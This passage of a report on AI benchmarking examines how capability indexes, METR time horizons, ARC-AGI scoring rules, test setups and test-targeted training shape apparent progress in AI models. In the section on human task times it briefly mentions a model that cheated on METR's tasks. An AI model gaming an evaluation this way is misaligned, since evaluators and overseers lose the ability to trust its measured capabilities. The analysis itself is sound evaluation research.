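The same kind of difference changes rankings among recent models. Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, according to Lee. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167, even though it led the overall index by 2 points. On tests of matching difficulty, a 3-point gap corresponds to about 6 percentage points if the test has WeirdML's slope and 16 if it has ARC-AGI's. A software company that chose between the two models by the overall index would have picked the one that was weaker at software engineering.

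A version of the index released in September 2026 gives each model four abilities. Its makers wanted to put people on the same scale as models. A single ability can't do this because most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on tests like GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so one number would have to place people both above and below those models. Each benchmark has four weights for how much it draws on each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

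The four abilities correspond roughly to solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. However, the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores for each test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the makers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last.

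Even with those assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. Also, no frontier model had taken the tests that most clearly define the older question-answering ability. There is good evidence that models differ in more than one way, but not enough to establish that there are exactly four abilities or to measure each model reliably on all of them.

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, had much denser but narrower data. It covers 4,395 open models, all tested on the same 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. Kearns used factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that explain why scores rise and fall together. The ordinary method, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, produced one dominant factor. This factor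 accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share and was correlated with model size.

Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size. The thesis therefore proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence scores along a logistic curve. Fitting it produced two factors of similar importance instead of one dominant factor. These two accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third accounted for 14%.

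The switch from a straight line to a logistic curve, rather than the addition of a size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without the size term, and it produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The number of abilities an analyst finds can therefore depend on a technical choice about how scores relate to ability.

After Kearns removed each task's relation to model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of the same size still tended to do well or badly across tasks. The structured model predicted strong models' scores on an unseen task with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

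### What one point is worth

Even if one number captured nearly all of a model's ability, equal differences in the number might not mean equal differences in ability. Lewis raises the same objection to the index as he does to log-odds. He thinks the index can rank models roughly but can't establish how much better one is than another.

In the example of P, Q and R, the step from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and the step from 50% to 88% as two only because the index uses a logistic formula. The index also assumes that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

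The choice of tests is also a problem because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, scores would keep moving quickly, and researchers could tell this apart from steady progress only by relying on the index's assumed curve. This is relevant to Epoch AI's finding, based mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, that progress sped up in 2024.

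Finally, even a perfect scale of success at benchmark questions may not be proportional to anything people care about. A school could measure exactly how students' odds of answering mathematics questions correctly rise with age and still not know whether a ten-year-old's yearly gain is as valuable as an undergraduate's.

The choice of curve matters least for long-run trends. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a moderate change in spacing would leave the overall picture much the same. Test design is a more serious concern because it could change the apparent rate of progress for years at a time.

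A point on the index has a definite meaning for a particular test. Gaining 10 points multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML. Saying that a model gained 10 points therefore summarises a set of predicted scores, which anyone can check. But the claim that a gain from 160 to 170 is as large as one from 130 to 140 needs further justification. Ho and colleagues suggest describing gains in multiples of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they admit that people's intuitions about that step are vague.

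### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale measures ability in a natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method as METR applied it to version 1.1 of its task suite. The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer.

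Several software engineers are timed on each task, usually making about four attempts in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate because it has no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded. The longest tasks have the weakest data. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

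Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times on its own, with the same instructions and scorer. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes. A logistic curve relates success to task length:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, and METR estimates a and b for each system. Doubling the task length lowers the log-odds of success by b. The time horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. The log-odds are zero at that length, so t = 2^(a/b).

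If a is 3.6 and b is 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The curve predicts success on 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of tasks a little over four hours long. To find the length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time, METR sets the log-odds to 1.39 instead of zero. That gives about 13 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The 80% and 50% horizons come from the same fitted curve, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently. If a system gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the system does no worse on short tasks. Better results can also lower the 50% horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its estimated 50% horizon would be about a quarter lower, because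 a steeper curve would cross 50% at a shorter task length.

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the original data, from 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon had been about an hour.

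The fitted line is more reliable as a description of past progress than as a forecast. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to the data from version 1.1. All four matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Saturation affects this scale as much as any other. When a system succeeds at almost every task in the suite, few tasks are near the length at which it fails half the time, so the horizon depends more on the assumed curve. METR (2026) found a mistake in the part of its calculation that discourages extreme curves. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. Version 1.1 included more long tasks, which reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

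### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then related difficulty to human time with a curve whose slope could change to fit the data.

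The suite's tasks got harder for AI systems fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose one system solves 50% of two-minute tasks and 46% of half-hour tasks, and a second system does 4 percentage points better at both lengths. The first system's horizon is 2 minutes. The second system solves 50% of half-hour tasks, so its horizon is 30 minutes. A gain of 4 points has therefore increased the horizon 15-fold.

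Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Their two new methods were more accurate on average than a straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference could have been chance. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes horizon estimates from the GPT-4 period much more than recent ones.

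The researchers also found that repeated attempts add less information than they appear to. If attempts were independent, a system would always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Because repeating a task mostly gives the same result, more varied tasks would improve the estimates more than extra attempts would.

Nguyen and Fithian's method estimates each system's ability before converting it into time. After simple rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore shows well how AI systems rank and progress on these tasks, but its labels in minutes and hours are less reliable where difficulty doesn't rise evenly with time. Difficulty may not rise evenly for tasks longer than those in the suite, which extend to about 30 hours.

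Lewis gives a different reason for not treating hours as units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined. He suggests that the time humans need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady improvement in AI produces exponential growth in horizons. On this view, the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the ECI reflect the same progress. Ho and colleagues' conversion is consistent with this, since it relates the ECI to the logarithm of the horizon.

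### How wrong the human times could be

METR's fit treats every task's length as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two successful attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in these lengths. The margins of error on the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

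The horizons themselves were much less certain. People differ widely in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that variation would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The error would barely affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months.

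METR estimates task length from successful attempts alone, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. People who run out of time or give up would usually have needed longer than those who finished. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.

An error that grows with task length would affect the trend more. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data. If the people who did the 27-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the 27-hour tasks would take 54 hours at the slower group's speed. A measured rise from 1 hour to 27 hours over 20 months would then be a rise from 1 hour to 54, and the doubling time would be 3.5 months instead of 4.2.

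These corrections also assume that METR has counted successes properly, which is becoming harder to do. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it treated attempts in which the model cheated, and their range was far wider than any produced by the reanalysis of human times.

### Choosing between the two scales

The index is the better choice for comparing many models over a long period. It covers mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, and Epoch AI can place a new model on it as soon as the model has a few informative benchmark scores. But its unit has no meaning outside the tests, so a manager who learns that a model has risen from 169 to 174 doesn't know which jobs to give it.

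A time horizon is easier to apply to a decision, provided the work resembles METR's tasks. A software team can compare a horizon of several hours with the length of its own assignments, although the model fails half the time at that length. In other fields, the relation between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it may be weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found a weak relation for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

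Converting one scale into the other combines the weaknesses of both. Ho and colleagues' relation held for the models and tasks in their data, but the same index may not correspond to the same horizon in other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the index are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work.

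Both scales can distinguish the best models only if they include tasks that those models sometimes fail. The index therefore needs harder benchmarks. The time horizon also requires timing skilled people on the harder tasks, and four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, about a month of work for one person.

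## Sudden gains on reasoning tests

On some of the hardest reasoning tests, the best models have gone from failing almost every item to solving almost every item in little more than a year, and on one test in under six months. Such a jump may mean that models have become much better at reasoning. It may also come from how the test awards points, a change in the test setup, or training aimed at the test or its format. Evaluators can check for each of these.

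### The record

Two of the tests are in mathematics. AIME, an American school competition, has 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. FrontierMath Tier 4 has problems that can take specialists weeks to solve, and a program checks whether the model's final answer is exactly right.

The ARC-AGI tests come from ARC Prize, a foundation that also runs contests on them. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. ARC-AGI-3 uses simple two-dimensional games that come without rules or a stated goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions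 a model takes on each level with a human baseline. A model earns 100% only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 74% (o1, September 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
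| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | no score at launch | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The first two rows give the history. OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used reasoning model. A preview of its successor, o3, then scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. General-purpose models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on that test. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported that o3 scored 3% on the harder version.

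Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, including 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup. For Claude Fable 5.2 on that setup, another of his November posts gives 79% and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 81.2%. The difference between the two Claude Fable 5.2 scores is too small to affect the argument.

Scores from the months in between make the rise on ARC-AGI-2 look less sudden. ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and its *Results* page lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In log-odds, the best score rose by about 3.0 in the first seven months and 2.6 in the next six, a nearly constant pace, so no single breakthrough is needed to explain the rise. The starting point is rough, though, because o3 scored 3% by solving only a handful of tasks.

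The FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test because Epoch AI repaired its answer keys in between, but the repairs account for very little of the rise. If a third of the original problems were faulty and the best model solved 5% of the full set, it solved at most 7.5% of the sound ones. The final score is equivalent to 40 right answers out of 41, which leaves almost no room to measure a stronger model.

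Wrong answer keys are less of a worry on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it.

Scores have risen most steeply on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score on the standard setup was 7.8% on 9 July 2026, 30.2% on 24 July and 62.7% on 2 September.

### Scoring rules and emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about sudden gains in relation to model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so researchers can't predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is three-digit arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it until they reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger versions did far better.

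*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule produces most of these jumps. An answer to an addition problem counts as correct only if every digit is correct. A model can therefore get steadily better at single digits while its score stays near zero, and the score then climbs quickly, for the same reason that completion of 20-step jobs does. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers by how close they came to the right digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the reported cases of emergence involved two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough rule.

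Hu and colleagues' experiment with repeated sampling supports this view, since it detected steady gains where scores had stayed at zero. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when smooth scoring rules replaced the harsh ones. The scoring rule therefore seems to explain many jumps, but probably not all of them.

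The dispute is mainly about whether anyone can predict a gain. The jump in correct sums matters even if accuracy on single digits improves smoothly, because a sum is useful only when all its digits are right. Evaluators should track single-digit accuracy for early warning and the share of correct sums to judge whether the model is useful yet.

Evaluators can rescore the same answers with partial credit to find out how much of a jump comes from the scoring rule. This works well for arithmetic but badly for ARC-AGI-2. In many of its puzzles, the output grid closely resembles the input grid, so a model that copied the input would get most cells right. A better check is to give the model many attempts at each puzzle and measure how often it succeeds.

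ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule could easily produce a jump in scores. At launch, the score for a level was the number of actions in the human baseline divided by the number the model used, squared. A model that needed five times as many actions as the baseline got 4%, one that needed twice as many got 25%, and one that needed the same number got 100%. A model that already finished every level could therefore go from 4% to 100% just by using fewer actions.

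Counting completed levels shows whether that happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The rise therefore came mostly from models finishing levels that earlier models could not, and the squaring explains little of it.

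This check doesn't rule out a subtler version of the scoring explanation. ARC Prize divides the ability it tests into four parts: exploring the game, building a model of how it works, choosing a goal, and planning the moves. Suppose a model must get all four right to finish a level, and that each succeeds independently. With a 50% chance on each part, the model would finish about 6% of levels. With a 90% chance, it would finish about 66%. Those figures are close to the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the four parts separately, but it shows how large, steady improvement in each part could look like a sudden jump in the overall score.

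### The same model under two setups

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the model's memory. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

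OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which replaces them with a summary. Without changing the model, these changes to the setup raised its score on the games that ARC Prize has published from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores use a standard setup, without any provider's special features, to keep comparisons fair. It now reports two kinds of score, one using the standard setup and the other using a provider adapter, which the table compares. ARC Prize says the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the provider adapter uses whatever memory features the model's developer has built.

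| Model | Games | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Published | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Hidden | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |

The order of the models depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but neither lead is secure. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 55 hidden games. With that many games, the difference between the two models on the standard setup has a standard error of up to about 8 points, and Fable 5.2's lead of 9 to 11 points is only slightly larger. With the adapter, both models are too close to the maximum score to compare.

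The ceiling also hides the effect of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning turned off it scored 35.2%, oddly higher than at low effort. With the adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and OpenAI's announcement puts the two scores side by side, with a footnote about the changed setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to this comparison, but the newer model still accounts for more than half of the 92-point difference. On the standard setup, it scores 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the adapter adds the other 37. If GPT-5.6 Sol gets the adapter's better memory first, it scores about 38% on the published games, and the newer model then adds about 62 points.

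The adapted setup also explains a substantial part, but not most, of the rise since the launch. Scores rose 99.5 points, from 0.5% in March to 100% in November. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard setup accounts for about 70 of those points, and Fable 5.2's score accounts for nearly 80.

ARC Prize also changed its standard setup around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, rewriting the instructions to explicitly invite models to pass notes to themselves from one turn to the next. Scores from March may therefore be slightly low compared with later ones. But the new wording can't be the main cause of the rise, because Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% and nearly all of the rise came afterwards.

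More elaborate setups pose a harder problem for this conclusion. Zeng and colleagues built a system called Schema that makes a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the published games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. The models themselves were unchanged, so on those games a good enough setup can produce nearly the whole rise in scores by itself.

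There are reasons to discount the 99%. Anyone designing such a system can study the published games, and ARC Prize has not verified the result. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also replayed it with a second model or a higher effort setting and kept the better score, which a player who doesn't know the score couldn't do.

Contest entries support the same conclusion, however, and they run under stricter conditions. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, compressed to run on limited hardware without internet access. It tests its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions and stores confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, although Frieder did not train it on the test games. The winning entry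 scored 72.56% in the final results, according to Faisal. Few open models have come near those scores on ARC Prize's results page, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, has 5.81%.

Frieder's entry included some extra training on records of the agent at work, so its result wasn't due to the setup alone. Still, these results suggest that by the summer of 2026 models could already learn unfamiliar games when someone built them a good way to keep and test what they had learned. Later models needed much less of that help. A researcher tracking progress from model to model should use the standard setup, which shows this improvement. A safety evaluator should pay more attention to elaborate setups, because a determined user can build them too.

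Readers need to know which setup produced each score, and that isn't always easy to find out. ARC Prize has promised to label them, but its results page lists all ARC-AGI-3 scores in one column, including the 97.46% that Gemini 4 Argon scored with the adapter.

### Training aimed at the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on puzzles like those in the test. This is legitimate if the developer discloses it, but the score then gives less reason to expect similar results elsewhere.

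The first big jump on ARC-AGI-1 raised this concern too. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for that purpose, and the preview still had to solve new ones, but the earlier models it was compared with had not had the same preparation. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured it at 53% at medium effort, compared with 75.7% for the preview. The preview also used far more computing power, so the difference doesn't show how much the training contributed.

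The clearest evidence of what narrow training can do comes from a much smaller model. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable general models in the world, had scored about the same a year earlier. The small model has nothing like Opus 4.5's general abilities, so a score in the thirties needn't reflect broad reasoning ability. This does not show that Opus 4.5 was trained for the puzzles.

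Keeping test items secret offers only partial protection, because a developer can generate many similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC Prize 2025* reports new forms of this kind of contamination. ARC puzzles are given to models as grids of numbers, and in some cases a model's written reasoning included the correct colour for each number, although the instructions never mentioned colours. The model must have been trained on data in this format, but that alone doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

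ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for because each game has its own rules, but developers could still build hundreds of practice games. François Chollet, who devised the tests, had expected models to saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it, but saturation took half that time.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the published games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The gap could equally mean that the model had seen the published games or that the hidden games are harder.

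A better check is a new test of the same ability in a different format, preferably one that appeared after the developer finished training the model. Witness, a separate puzzle benchmark, is one such test, and Claude Opus 5 did no better on it than Kimi K3 or Claude Fable 5. That result is the main reason to suspect that part of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 is narrow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize instead credits the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 was the first model to complete five of the published games, and it wrote out reflections as equations, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

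OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Because both models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Both scores are far lower, and the reason may be that the newer flaws are harder as well as less familiar. But the gap between the models grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, so exposure to old flaws can't explain Astra's advantage. There is no such comparison for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

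### Whether other tests showed the same gain

If a model has really become better at reasoning, it should also improve on other reasoning tests, provided they leave room for higher scores. The table gives scores for three models released within two months of one another. The scores come from OpenAI's announcement, except for Astra's score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize measured.

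| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores on the three older tests rose only slightly, by 1.0 point on ARC-AGI-1, 2.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 1.4 on GPQA Diamond. These tests had too little headroom to show a large gain, so a reader with only their results would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, whether or not it had. For the same reason, the agreement among the three tests is not evidence against the rise on ARC-AGI-3.

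Opus 5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-1, did worse on the next three tests, and then scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. If Opus 5 were better at reasoning in general, it should also have scored higher on FrontierMath, where both models still had room to improve. The test setup may explain the difference. OpenAI complained that the standard setup discarded its model's reasoning, and The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. With its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the published games. If those games are only slightly easier than the hidden ones, that would remove most or all of the gap. ARC-AGI-3 therefore provides little evidence about which of the two models reasons better.

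GPT-6 Astra's gain holds up much better across other tests. It scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in every row of the table, and by 14.6 points on FrontierMath. OpenAI's announcement also includes tests that leave more room for improvement. The score rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, where a model does research tasks by typing commands, from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating office work, and from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. None of these tests resembles a puzzle game, so training on puzzle games is unlikely to have caused these gains.

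Scores barely changed on other tests that had room for improvement. DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, went from 72.7% to 74.1%, and LifeSciBench, on biology, went from 59.9% to 60.3%. The two models scored 60.9 and 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anyone who followed only that index would have missed the change, and ARC-AGI-3 alone would have made it seem to affect everything. Improvements this large on several unrelated tests are hard to explain by selection alone, but OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the typical gain on tests outside the announcement may well be smaller.

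What the models do during a test gives further evidence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy that researchers had written for each published game, to find where each model went wrong. If a later model stops making those errors, its higher score probably comes from understanding the games better. GPT-6 Astra's records fit that explanation. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand, listing where objects were, how they affected each other and which actions to take, in order. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a small program to solve mazes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards as it met them. It could not have memorised such rules for hidden games, but it could have learned the habit of writing them down from practice on similar ones.

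ARC Prize calls Astra's near-perfect score a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says that Astra is not artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a full score would not prove general intelligence, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. It also expects a generally intelligent system to succeed on the standard setup, where even the best model still falls about 20 points short.

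OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the published games. A model can therefore play much better than most people and still score below 100%, and a model that scores 30% is only 18 points below the estimated human average.

ARC Prize is working on a fourth version, due in early 2027, which Faisal says will test whether models can come up with new ideas. If its first scores are close to zero, they will be poor evidence of the models' abilities on older tasks. The same was true of the first ARC-AGI-3 scores in March, when models that scored under 1% were already solving difficult problems in mathematics and programming.

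### Faster progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better than any single test for detecting a change in the overall pace of AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, notes that progress on the index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's time horizons also began growing faster, doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every 7.

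To detect a change like this, analysts fit a straight line to the scores over time of models that set a new record on the index when they came out. They then fit a line that may bend once, at whatever date fits best. If the bent line fits much better, progress changed speed. To test how quickly they could detect such a change, Ho and colleagues generated artificial benchmark data in which progress doubled in speed on a known date. They could reliably detect the doubling within two to three months.

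A new speed-up would probably take longer to confirm than the simulations suggest, because real data are messier than simulated data. If the current rate of about 14 points a year doubled, the best score would be only about 2 to 4 points above the old trend after two or three months, and new results alone can shift a model's estimated score by about that much.

The change in 2024 doesn't have this problem, because more than two years of later models are now available. If progress had continued at half its current speed, the best score would have been about 14 points lower after two years. New results usually shift an estimate by far less than that, so there is little doubt that the index rose faster after 2024 than before.

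The date of the change is less certain. Ho and colleagues assumed a single bend in the trend, but they point out that a real acceleration might be gradual. In that case, their method would still give a single date, even if nothing special happened then. The estimated date, early 2024, is before the first reasoning models came out that September, so those models could have caused the whole change only if the estimate is some months too early.

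A more serious objection is that the choice of benchmarks may have produced the speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* raises this objection about METR's tasks, which mostly involve programming, a field that AI companies have worked on especially hard. The index also relies heavily on programming and mathematics, so the two measures would rise together if progress had sped up only in those fields. This makes the index a weaker independent check than the post suggests.

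A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that scores in every field rose by 7 points a year before 2024, and that scores in mathematics and programming have since risen by 16 points a year while all other fields have stayed at 7. If three quarters of the benchmarks are in mathematics and programming, the average score now rises by about 14 points a year, and progress seems to have doubled in speed. If only a quarter are, the average for the same models rises by about 9 points a year.

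The post attributes the faster pace largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for each success. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and those are also the easiest fields to build benchmarks for. If the post is right, the speed-up is real in the fields that benchmarks cover well, but possibly much weaker in others.

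The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. But in November 2026, time horizons on METR's tasks were still doubling about as fast. That makes it less likely that the faster pace was a brief anomaly, but this evidence also comes from software, so it doesn't answer the objection.

Fitting the trend separately for each field would show whether abilities outside mathematics and software engineering also began to improve faster in 2024. Epoch AI already has indexes for those two fields. A third could combine tests of other abilities, such as interpreting images, working with long documents and answering factual questions. It would need enough difficult questions to measure the gains of the strongest models, and the older tests in these fields have a shrinking number of these.

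## Comparing benchmark scores with real work

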